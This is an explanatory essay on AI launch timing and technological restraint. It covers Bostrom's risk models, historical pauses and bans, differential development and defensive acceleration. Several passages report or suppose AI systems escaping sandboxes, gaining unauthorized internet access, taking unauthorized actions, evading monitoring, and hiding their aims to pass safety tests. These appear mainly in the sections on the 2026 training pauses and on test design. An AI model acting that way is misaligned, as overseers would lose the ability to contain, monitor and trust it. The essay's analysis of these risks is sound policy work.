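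Other assumptions change the eight-month wait considerably. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens it to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice at the same discount rate is to launch immediately. In Bostrom's calculations, people who value each extra year less the longer they live would wait somewhat longer, though this seldom changes the overall conclusion.

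Better medicine without superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer. If it halved the death rate before launch, the wait in the same example, without discounting, would rise from eight months to 6.6 years. Bostrom gives a more extreme case, in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

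The best launch date also differs between people. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should favour an immediate launch at any risk up to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait four years if the risk starts at 20%. Bostrom notes that giving more weight to the worst off would usually mean an earlier date, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

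He considers the opposite view, that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would favour a later launch, but he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study that found more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

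### Fast development and a short pause

Safety work might not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides it into a first phase, before anyone has a system capable enough to launch, and a second phase, when the system exists but its developers are holding it back. Researchers work with weaker systems and theories in the first phase, but in the second they can examine the real system and use it to help with their research.

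He expects progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months of the second phase, fast for about another year, and slower after that, as researchers run out of easy problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%.

Suppose the risk is 20% when the system becomes available, the very rapid stage lasts three months, and the fast stage lasts a year. The risk falls to 14.8% by the end of the first stage and to 11.1% by the end of the second. If it would then fall by only 5% a year, the threshold in Bostrom's basic formula rises from 8% to 32%, and the best choice is to launch right away. The pause ends after 15 months because research has slowed, even though the system still has an 11% chance of killing everyone.

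In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If people can also control the first phase, it is often best to shorten it. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, the launch happens after 1.3 years instead of the five it would take without any speeding up or pausing.

This advice depends on the optimistic assumption that the second phase is safe. In the model, all the risk comes from launching the system, so researchers can study the finished system for a year without danger. If it could escape or deceive them during that year, the pause would be dangerous too, and there would be less reason to hurry to reach it.

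In a further model, the system's risk when it becomes available is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. By the first test the average risk is 40%. Passing lowers this average to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%.

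The best plan is then to let test results determine the launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. They typically launch within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous at the start. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

The tests also have to be hard for the system to cheat. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or abilities, and he sees early signs of such awareness in present systems. A dangerous system that could recognize a test would pass more often than the model allows, so a run of passes would be weak evidence of safety.

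### Objections to Bostrom's model

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom's model measures only how long and how well people live, while people also care about other things, including what happens after their deaths. He expects that most ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the straw polls in which most people refused a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long and happy life offer some support.

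Bostrom argues that old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancel out young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only people who are already alive, and even a fairly weak concern for future generations is enough to overturn the advice to hurry. One reader of the paper suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the longest acceptable wait from eight months to about 11 years and reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

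*full speed ahead* also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. This is a strong objection to a company launching on its own authority. It doesn't determine the best launch date, because a long delay also harms people who may not have agreed to it, especially those who will die before it ends.

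Other critics pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a launch had a 10% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives that were as bad as the hoped-for lives are good. The highest acceptable risk of extinction, in a choice between launching now and never launching, would fall from 97% to 77%.

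Another difficulty is that Bostrom lets x stand for either the chance that the launch kills everyone or the share of humanity that it kills. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the same rule, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find that monstrous and want a rule that gave some weight to who receives the extra years.

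Häggström suspects that Bostrom can put forward a reckless conclusion and then disown it as the result of a calculation. The paper does say that it supports no particular policy, and it lists many ways a pause could go wrong. In online replies to critics, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position, and that it is normal in philosophy to work out what each part implies. He also pointed out that his earlier papers were just as one-sided in favour of the impersonal view, and that governments generally put their current citizens well ahead of people in the distant future.

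This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves out the impersonal half of the analysis, which Bostrom said might never get done. Binder's threshold gives a rough idea of what that half could show. Suppose that, for the system that starts the second phase with a 20% risk, the stage with 5% annual progress lasts five years before progress drops to 2%. The best pause was 15 months for the average person alive today, but it would be about 36 years for humanity as a whole, facing a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

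## Have societies given up powerful technologies, and for how long?

The timing models assume that people can hold a technology back for as long as they choose. Many writers on existential risk doubt this. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave the best-known reason, which he called the technological completion conjecture.

### The completion conjecture and its critics

Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A ban or a lack of funding can delay a technology, but general improvements in instruments and scientific understanding make it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people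 never developed a technology they could have developed, even though other research continued.

The second possibility amounts to giving up one technology for good. If the conjecture is true, no selective ban on an important capability can last forever. The conjecture does not rule out a permanent halt to all research, because it applies only while research continues. It also sets no deadline, so it allows the thirty-year delay that Binder's model recommends for a technology with a 20% risk, or even a delay of a thousand years. People might also obtain a capability and never use it.

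Past cases show how long restraint has lasted so far, which is more useful to know for a pause than whether it will last forever. They can't be used to disprove a claim about the unlimited future, because any technology that people have given up might still come back.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, accuse existential risk researchers of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people decide. They find a subtler version in the view that military and economic competition will force someone to build any technology that gives a large strategic advantage. Others in the field think controlling technology is possible but too difficult to be worth attempting. Cremer and Kemp argue that all these views lead writers to dismiss bans without showing that bans fail. They also find the determinist position ironic, because if the world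 cannot avoid building dangerous technologies, it is already locked in to the kind of future these writers most want to prevent.

The charge fits how people use the conjecture better than what Bostrom wrote, since he allows that societies can choose the order and timing of inventions. Cremer and Kemp's main counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 treaty then banned hostile uses of such techniques. Cremer and Kemp think the treaty curtailed further research. But the weapon that armies gave up had never clearly worked, and the treaty permits peaceful weather modification. Several countries still seed clouds to make rain.

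### Two collections of cases

A single example can't settle the dispute, and two projects have looked for more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work, then choose a promising one to study.

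In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, yet climate scientists treated research on it as taboo for 32 years, from 1974 until 2006. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the editor of a major climate journal then broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Campaigners have still managed to stop outdoor experiments.

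AI Impacts gives a good reason to doubt its own cases. The people who held back might not have had much to gain. Faster trials of a covid vaccine could have saved many lives, but a company that finished two months earlier would not necessarily have sold many more doses, so its incentive to run them may have been much smaller than their value to society.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled the other collection. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a wide range of abandoned projects, including radiological weapons and a plan by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas later put his full list at about 160 candidate cases and said many of them needed much more investigation. He thinks people underestimate restraint because failures of arms control are famous, while weapons that nobody built get little attention.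 People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

Maas is probably right about this bias, but his list can't correct it. Both projects collected cases of restraint, and neither counted the tempting technologies that people developed. With 160 cases, restraint would be the normal outcome if there were 200 tempting technologies in all, but very rare if there were 20,000.

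Some entries also have little to do with danger. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. This shows that an invention can arrive long after it becomes possible, but not that people can choose to go without something they want. Secret violations also look like restraint until someone exposes them. A list compiled in 1978 would probably have included the Soviet Union's renunciation of biological weapons, which it was secretly violating.

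### Pauses in biology

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which join DNA from different organisms, became the model for many later pauses. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Berg later recalled that scientists observed the request, although no law required it.

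The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The direct effects were a short delay and then some years of expensive precautions. The US National Institutes of Health began to relax these precautions at the end of 1978, as the feared dangers did not appear.

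The conditions for a pause were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and they had a specific question to answer before resuming. Companies had not yet invested much in the technology.

Disputes over research that makes viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, have been harder to settle. In January 2012, scientists who had made bird flu spread between ferrets agreed to pause their work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said this stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the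 government introduced a special review for such work.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy. Officials missed their 120-day deadline, so the pause became open-ended.

Both American pauses applied to federal funding, so privately funded laboratories and other governments could continue the research. The benefits lost to the pauses are also hard to measure. Some of the research aims to identify dangerous strains early or help develop vaccines, but supporters and opponents disagree about how much it contributes to either, and three years without funding did little to resolve the disagreement.

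### Weapons that states renounced

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and Joy took this decision as his main precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, extended the ban to all countries that joined. The United States gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The Soviet Union had violated the treaty from the day it took effect until the country collapsed. The US State Department still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive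 programme, which Russia denies.

The treaty had no inspection system, and Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans were cheating too. The violation also weakens Joy's argument that the American decision made the country safer by denying terrorists something to copy. Denying them that required every large programme to stop. When the Soviet programme collapsed, it left many unemployed scientists who knew how to make the weapons.

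Still, the treaty probably had some effect. Most countries have never tried to build biological weapons, and those that do have to hide it, which makes testing and training harder. Many states have shown long-lasting restraint, but the treaty has failed to stop the technology.

Verfassungsblog lists an older case, a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed the country from 1603. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In Perrin's account, the shoguns then restricted gunmaking to a few licensed workshops, and the samurai went back to swords.

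Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. The shoguns controlled guns but never banned them outright, and regional lords kept stocks in their armouries. David Howell has shown that villagers owned many guns for hunting and scaring animals away from crops. The end of the civil wars is a simpler explanation for the decline in military gunmaking. Gun designs changed little because a country at peace had little use for better ones.

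Japan's restriction was partial, and it lasted because a single government had defeated its domestic rivals and kept most foreigners out. It became untenable after 1853, when American warships arrived to demand trade. Japan was too weak to refuse, so it accepted unequal treaties, and its rulers hurried to acquire modern weapons. An armed rival nearby would presumably have forced them to do so much earlier.

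### German nuclear power

Civilian technologies can be easier to give up than weapons, but people may replace them with something worse. In 2000 a German government agreed to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 another postponed the closures. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, that government reversed its decision and shut eight of the country's 17 reactors almost immediately. The last three closed in April 2023. Operators are dismantling the plants, so a government that wanted nuclear power again would have to build new ones.

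Economists have estimated the kind of harm that *Safe Stasis Fallacy* described but did not measure. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the electricity system would have run without the nuclear closures that followed Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. A 2019 version of their paper estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The published version puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. This cost depends on how deadly a given amount of pollution is, and it should fall as wind and solar power replace coal. But the closures would be justified on safety grounds only if nuclear accidents were far more likely or more harmful than most estimates suggest.

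Several countries, including Germany, have restricted nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates their combined losses at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

Restraint of this kind can also reinforce itself. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and builders of nuclear plants did so until about 1970. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn to make them cheaper and safer. High costs in turn became a reason not to build. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering point to a lack of evidence that it is safe while preventing the experiments that could provide that evidence.

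### Mirror life

Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants.

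They asked researchers not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is much smaller than they think. Several of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Their request has no end date, but such evidence would end it, and scientists could test some of the relevant claims without making a mirror organism.

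Nearly two years later, the halt still depends mainly on persuasion, and scientists disagree about how much it should cover. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but it would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. In 2025 some researchers wanted to stop before making a mirror ribosome, while the chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued against halting such research.

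The halt has required little sacrifice so far. The 2024 warning estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody has had to give up a working technology or been able to break the agreement. The halt will be harder to maintain once a laboratory could make a mirror cell with a year or two of work.

### AI training in 2026

In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause, but no major AI company paused. Two companies did in the summer of 2026, because of incidents with their own systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, training to prepare its latest models for deployment stopped for two weeks.

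Anthropic then disclosed that it had also paused some training. The company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

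OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, and the company fixed the flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

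OpenAI itself decided when its security work was sufficient to resume frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

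Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. The delay continues, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

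Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help create later ones, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

A six-week delay is significant in this industry. Amodei says that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, or a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

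The gain in safety may be modest. In the fastest stage of Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk of launching a system at a rate of 70% a year. At that rate, an 11-day pause would cut a 20% risk to about 19.3%, and a six-week pause would cut it to about 17.4%. The comparison is rough because these pauses were partly meant to repair security, and a single repair can matter a great deal. In the model, companies would need much longer pauses, or many of them, to get most of the benefit.

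### Why some restraint lasts longer

| Case | Who decided | How long it lasted | What ended it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading biologists | 7 months | Agreed safety rules | A short delay, then expensive precautions |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The US government, then a treaty | Over 50 years in the US, but the Soviet Union cheated | Still in force | Little for states with nuclear weapons |
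| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | The shoguns | Up to 250 years, as a partial restriction | Foreign pressure | Military weakness |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | The US government | 3 years and 2 months | A new review process | 21 projects stopped, 10 of them later exempted |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | The US president | Open-ended | Meant to end with a new policy | Suspended research |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The German government | Complete since 2023 | Still in force | About 1,100 deaths a year in one estimate |
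| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists in the field | Nearly 2 years so far | Still in force | Very little yet |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | The company | 11 days | Security repairs | A short delay |
| Anthropic pretraining, November 2026 | The company | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January | Part of its lead over rivals |

The shortest halts were short largely by design, so their length doesn't make them failures. The biologists who called a halt in 1974 wanted time to write safety rules, and they got it. The ban on biological weapons has lasted far longer, but for at least 17 years it failed to stop the world's largest programme.

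Military value makes restraint harder, as the Soviet case shows, but not impossible. Verfassungsblog counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and most ended without a lasting arsenal. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Many of the other states could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, so they gave up on having their own bomb but kept deterrence. Their decisions kept the number of nuclear states low, which probably reduced the danger, but those nuclear states kept and improved the technology.

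How long a halt lasts also depends heavily on how many groups are able to break it. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of doing so each year, independently of the others. With one group, the halt has an even chance of lasting about 13.5 years. With three groups, this falls to 4.5 years, and with thirty, to less than six months. In practice the groups aren't independent, since one that suspects the others of cheating is more likely to cheat as well. The number of capable groups also tends to rise as general progress makes the forbidden technology easier to develop, which is the process behind the completion conjecture. A halt on mirror life is easier to maintain now because very few laboratories could attempt to create it, but their number may grow.

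A halt is also easier to maintain when violations are obvious. Nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret for long. But the Soviet Union could hide biological weapons work behind civilian research, because the same equipment can produce vaccines and pathogens. AI Impacts expects a similar problem with AI, because a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspections could help, though they bring their own difficulties.

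Good substitutes reduce the temptation to break restrictions on a technology. Chemists can make many mirror-image molecules without creating a mirror organism, and molecular biologists in 1975 could do most of what they wanted with weakened bacteria. Germany could phase out nuclear power because it had other sources of electricity, though much of the replacement was coal.

According to Verfassungsblog, countries and companies have more easily abandoned technologies that needed many years of work before anyone could profit from them, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI has few of these traits. AI companies can sell each improvement almost at once, and several are competing to do so. A company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, so it can sustain a delay of a few weeks. A delay of several years would be much harder to sustain alone,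 because customers would move to rivals with better models.

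## Can dangerous technologies be given up while others advance?

A temporary ban on a technology may be enough. If it delays a deadly virus for ten years and researchers find a vaccine in that time, it has prevented most of the harm. Bostrom turned this idea into a general policy in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought a completely effective ban would be extremely difficult for any technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

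Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended differential technological development, which means delaying technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that lower it.

### Why the order matters

Suppose someone works out how to make a deadly pathogen in 2040, a reliable defence arrives in 2050, and the hazard rate in between is 1% a year. The risk over those ten years is 9.5%. Bringing the defence forward by five years, or delaying the pathogen by five, cuts the risk to 4.9%. Delaying both by five years leaves the risk at 9.5% and shifts it to the period from 2045 to 2055.

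A halt on all research in 2035 would prevent the pathogen but also the defence, which might have worked against natural diseases too. A halt in 2045 would be far worse, because the pathogen would already exist and the defence would never arrive. In both years, it would be better to stop work on the pathogen and continue work on the defence. Differential development is therefore an alternative to both advancing everything and stopping everything. Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment had also ruled out particular designs, but Bostrom made the timing of defences part of the policy.

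Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives two examples of how developing technologies in a different order might have helped. If doctors had discovered vaccination before sailors crossed the Atlantic, the Americas might have escaped their worst epidemics. If engineers had built space rockets before anyone discovered radioactivity, people might have settled other planets before they could fight a nuclear war. The first example is more convincing, because people in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549 and the technique did not require ocean-going ships. The second requires settlements that could survive without supplies from Earth, which nobody can build yet.

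Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Their model was climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from existing ones. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Climate example | Pathogen example |
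|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself less harmful | Carbon capture at a coal plant | Laboratory strains that cannot survive outside |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Sea walls | Vaccines and masks |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit in a less risky way | Solar power | Harmless viruses that stand in for dangerous ones in experiments |

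Substitutes have a political advantage because they reduce demand for the dangerous technology as well as the harm it does. A government that wants to close coal plants will meet less resistance once solar power is cheaper.

Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one consideration among many. It works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

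### Speeding up only the dangerous part

The growth models give another reason to treat technologies differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology together. Their argument may not hold if safety improves independently of other technology.

The simplest such case has two factors. Let A be the level of risky technology, which grows at a rate g, and let B be a safety index, where a lower number means a safer world, which falls at a rate k. The hazard rate is their product:

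δ(t) = A(t) × B(t) = δ₀ e^((g − k)t)

where δ₀ is today's hazard rate. If k is larger than g, the hazard shrinks towards zero, and the cumulative risk over all time is

R = δ₀ / (k − g)

If k is equal to g or smaller, the hazard never falls, and catastrophe is certain in the end. With a hazard of 0.1% a year today, the chances of surviving indefinitely are:

| Policy | Growth of risky technology (g) | Fall in safety index (k) | Long-run survival |
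|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 1% | 2% | 90% |
| Speed up risky technology by half | 1.5% | 2% | 82% |
| Double the speed of risky technology | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Double the speed of both | 2% | 4% | 95% |
| Halt only risky technology | 0% | 2% | 95% |
| Halt both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, doubling the speed of everything does as much good as halting only the risky technology, because both policies widen the gap between k and g from one percentage point to two. Doubling the speed of only the risky technology closes the gap and lowers the chance of long-run survival from 90% to zero.

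The acceleration is that harmful only if it lasts. If the risky technology instead jumped ahead by ten years once and then grew at its old rate, the cumulative risk would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.11, and the chance of survival would fall by less than one percentage point.

The last row depends on why the safety index falls. If it falls because researchers invent vaccines, a general halt stops the improvement and eventually proves fatal. If it falls because governments learn to handle crises, it may keep falling even when all research stops, and a general halt would then be as good as halting only the risky technology. The example doesn't show which is more realistic, but someone who recommends a general halt has to believe that safety depends largely on things other than new technology.

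### Vaccines and viruses

This approach is hard to apply to pathogen research. Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them. But much of the research could fall into either group. Virologists may have to infect animals with a live virus to find out whether a vaccine works. Some vaccines use a harmless virus as a carrier, and they work better if that virus can avoid the patient's existing immunity. Someone designing a weapon would want a virus with the same ability.

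Dangerous work can be hard even to recognize in advance. In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia published an experiment from a project to control plagues of mice by making them infertile. They had added a gene for interleukin-4, a signal in the immune system, to the mousepox virus. The altered virus instead suppressed part of the immune response, killing mice of a strain that normally resists mousepox and even some that the researchers had vaccinated.

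A funder screening proposals for danger would probably have classed mouse contraception as safe. But two other immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, soon argued that earlier work on interleukin-4 had made the result predictable. If they were right, a review by the relevant specialists might have caught the danger, but only if someone had thought to request one.

Sandberg relates this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the social scientist David Collingridge. People can most easily redirect a technology when it is new, but at that stage few know what it will do, or even that it will affect them. By the time the effects are obvious, companies and professions depend on it.

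Bostrom's own recommendations show how uncertain such forecasts are. In *Existential Risks* he wanted superintelligence early, because it would help with other dangers and its own dangers would have to be faced eventually. He also saw a strong case for pursuing information technology as vigorously as possible. By 2014 he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, so he had apparently changed his mind about whether to speed up or slow down an entire industry.

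Safety research may also depend on the dangerous research. Suppose that in the two-factor example, some of the 2% annual improvement in safety comes from studying the risky technology and would be lost if people halted it. If half a percentage point is lost, halting still raises the chance of long-run survival from 90% to 94%. If a full point is lost, halting makes no difference. Losing one and a half points lowers the chance to 82%, and losing both points lowers it to zero. So safety research's dependence on dangerous research justifies continuing that research only if it contributes more to safety than it adds to danger.

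Different kinds of pathogen research would probably fall on different sides of that line. Engineers can improve masks, ventilation and sewage monitoring without dangerous experiments, and these measures may work against unknown pathogens. Gain-of-function experiments add directly to the danger, and their benefits are uncertain. A funder could move money from such experiments to ventilation without deciding what to do about the large body of ordinary virology in between. The decision is harder for a technology with both safe and dangerous uses, such as a mirror ribosome.

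Funders have some power over timing. Sandberg observes that bans affect research and commercial development more than use, because scientists work openly and need grants. This is encouraging for pathogen research, where small groups may depend on discoveries they couldn't have made themselves. But other funders can step in. After Congress barred federal money in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, private donors and several states paid for it instead.

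Restrictions can also work against differential development by slowing useful research more than harmful activity. According to Sandberg, bans on recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research into them, while illegal producers kept finding new drugs and better ways to make them. A badly designed rule on pathogens could likewise burden vaccine laboratories without affecting a secret weapons programme.

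### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought these ideas to a much wider audience. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had attacked people who wanted to restrain technology. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay cannot be reduced to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

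Buterin called his position d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He differs on this from Bostrom, whose 2002 list of technologies to speed up included surveillance.

Buterin's argument is partly political. Where attacking is easy, people either face a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who stays in charge permanently. Good defences make the protector less necessary. For example, people who can filter the air in their own buildings have less reason to give officials the power to close those buildings. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves, and mentions the possibility that government-funded research on viruses caused the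 covid pandemic.

He also argues that a general slowdown would be unstable, because whoever finds the best deniable way to cheat gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, giving nuclear non-proliferation as an example, but doesn't believe it can work for ever. Defences depend less on restraint, since many are useful in ordinary life. Solar panels and batteries, for example, provide cheap electricity and can still supply it if an attacker disables the grid.

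The market still won't supply enough protective technologies. A company that cleans the air in one building also protects people elsewhere by slowing an epidemic, but it can't charge them for that protection. Nielsen sees aligning the market with differential development as a central problem. Buterin proposes new ways to fund such projects, including one in which human jurors make a small number of comparisons between projects and AI models extend their judgments to thousands more. It is unclear whether this would raise nearly enough money, because the method only divides money that donors have already given.

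### How much can defence do?

Buterin's historical evidence comes from problems such as urban smog and the hole in the ozone layer, where one generation of technology did the damage and people deliberately developed another to repair it. In each case they had decades to notice the damage and respond. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to respond afterwards, so people would have to build defences before it happened.

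Even an excellent defence may only keep pace with the threat. A defence that stops 90% of attacks cuts the hazard rate to a tenth, but a tenfold increase in the number of people able to attack would cancel the gain. Defence would have to keep improving faster than attack, as in the two-factor example.

Some defences also help the attacker. A country with a reliable missile shield might be more willing to strike first, because the shield would have to stop only the enemy missiles that survived the strike. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 largely for this reason. Buterin's preference for openness could also conflict with his preference for defence. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which anyone with ordinary medical equipment can make a vaccine from published instructions. The same equipment might make it easier to produce the pathogen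 too.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that defences may arrive too late. AI safety researchers told him that if superintelligence is only a few years away, people must slow down the bad technologies as well as accelerate the good ones. He largely accepts this. He favours holding people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do, as well as the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. If that proved too weak, defensive acceleration for AI could include a pause, and he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

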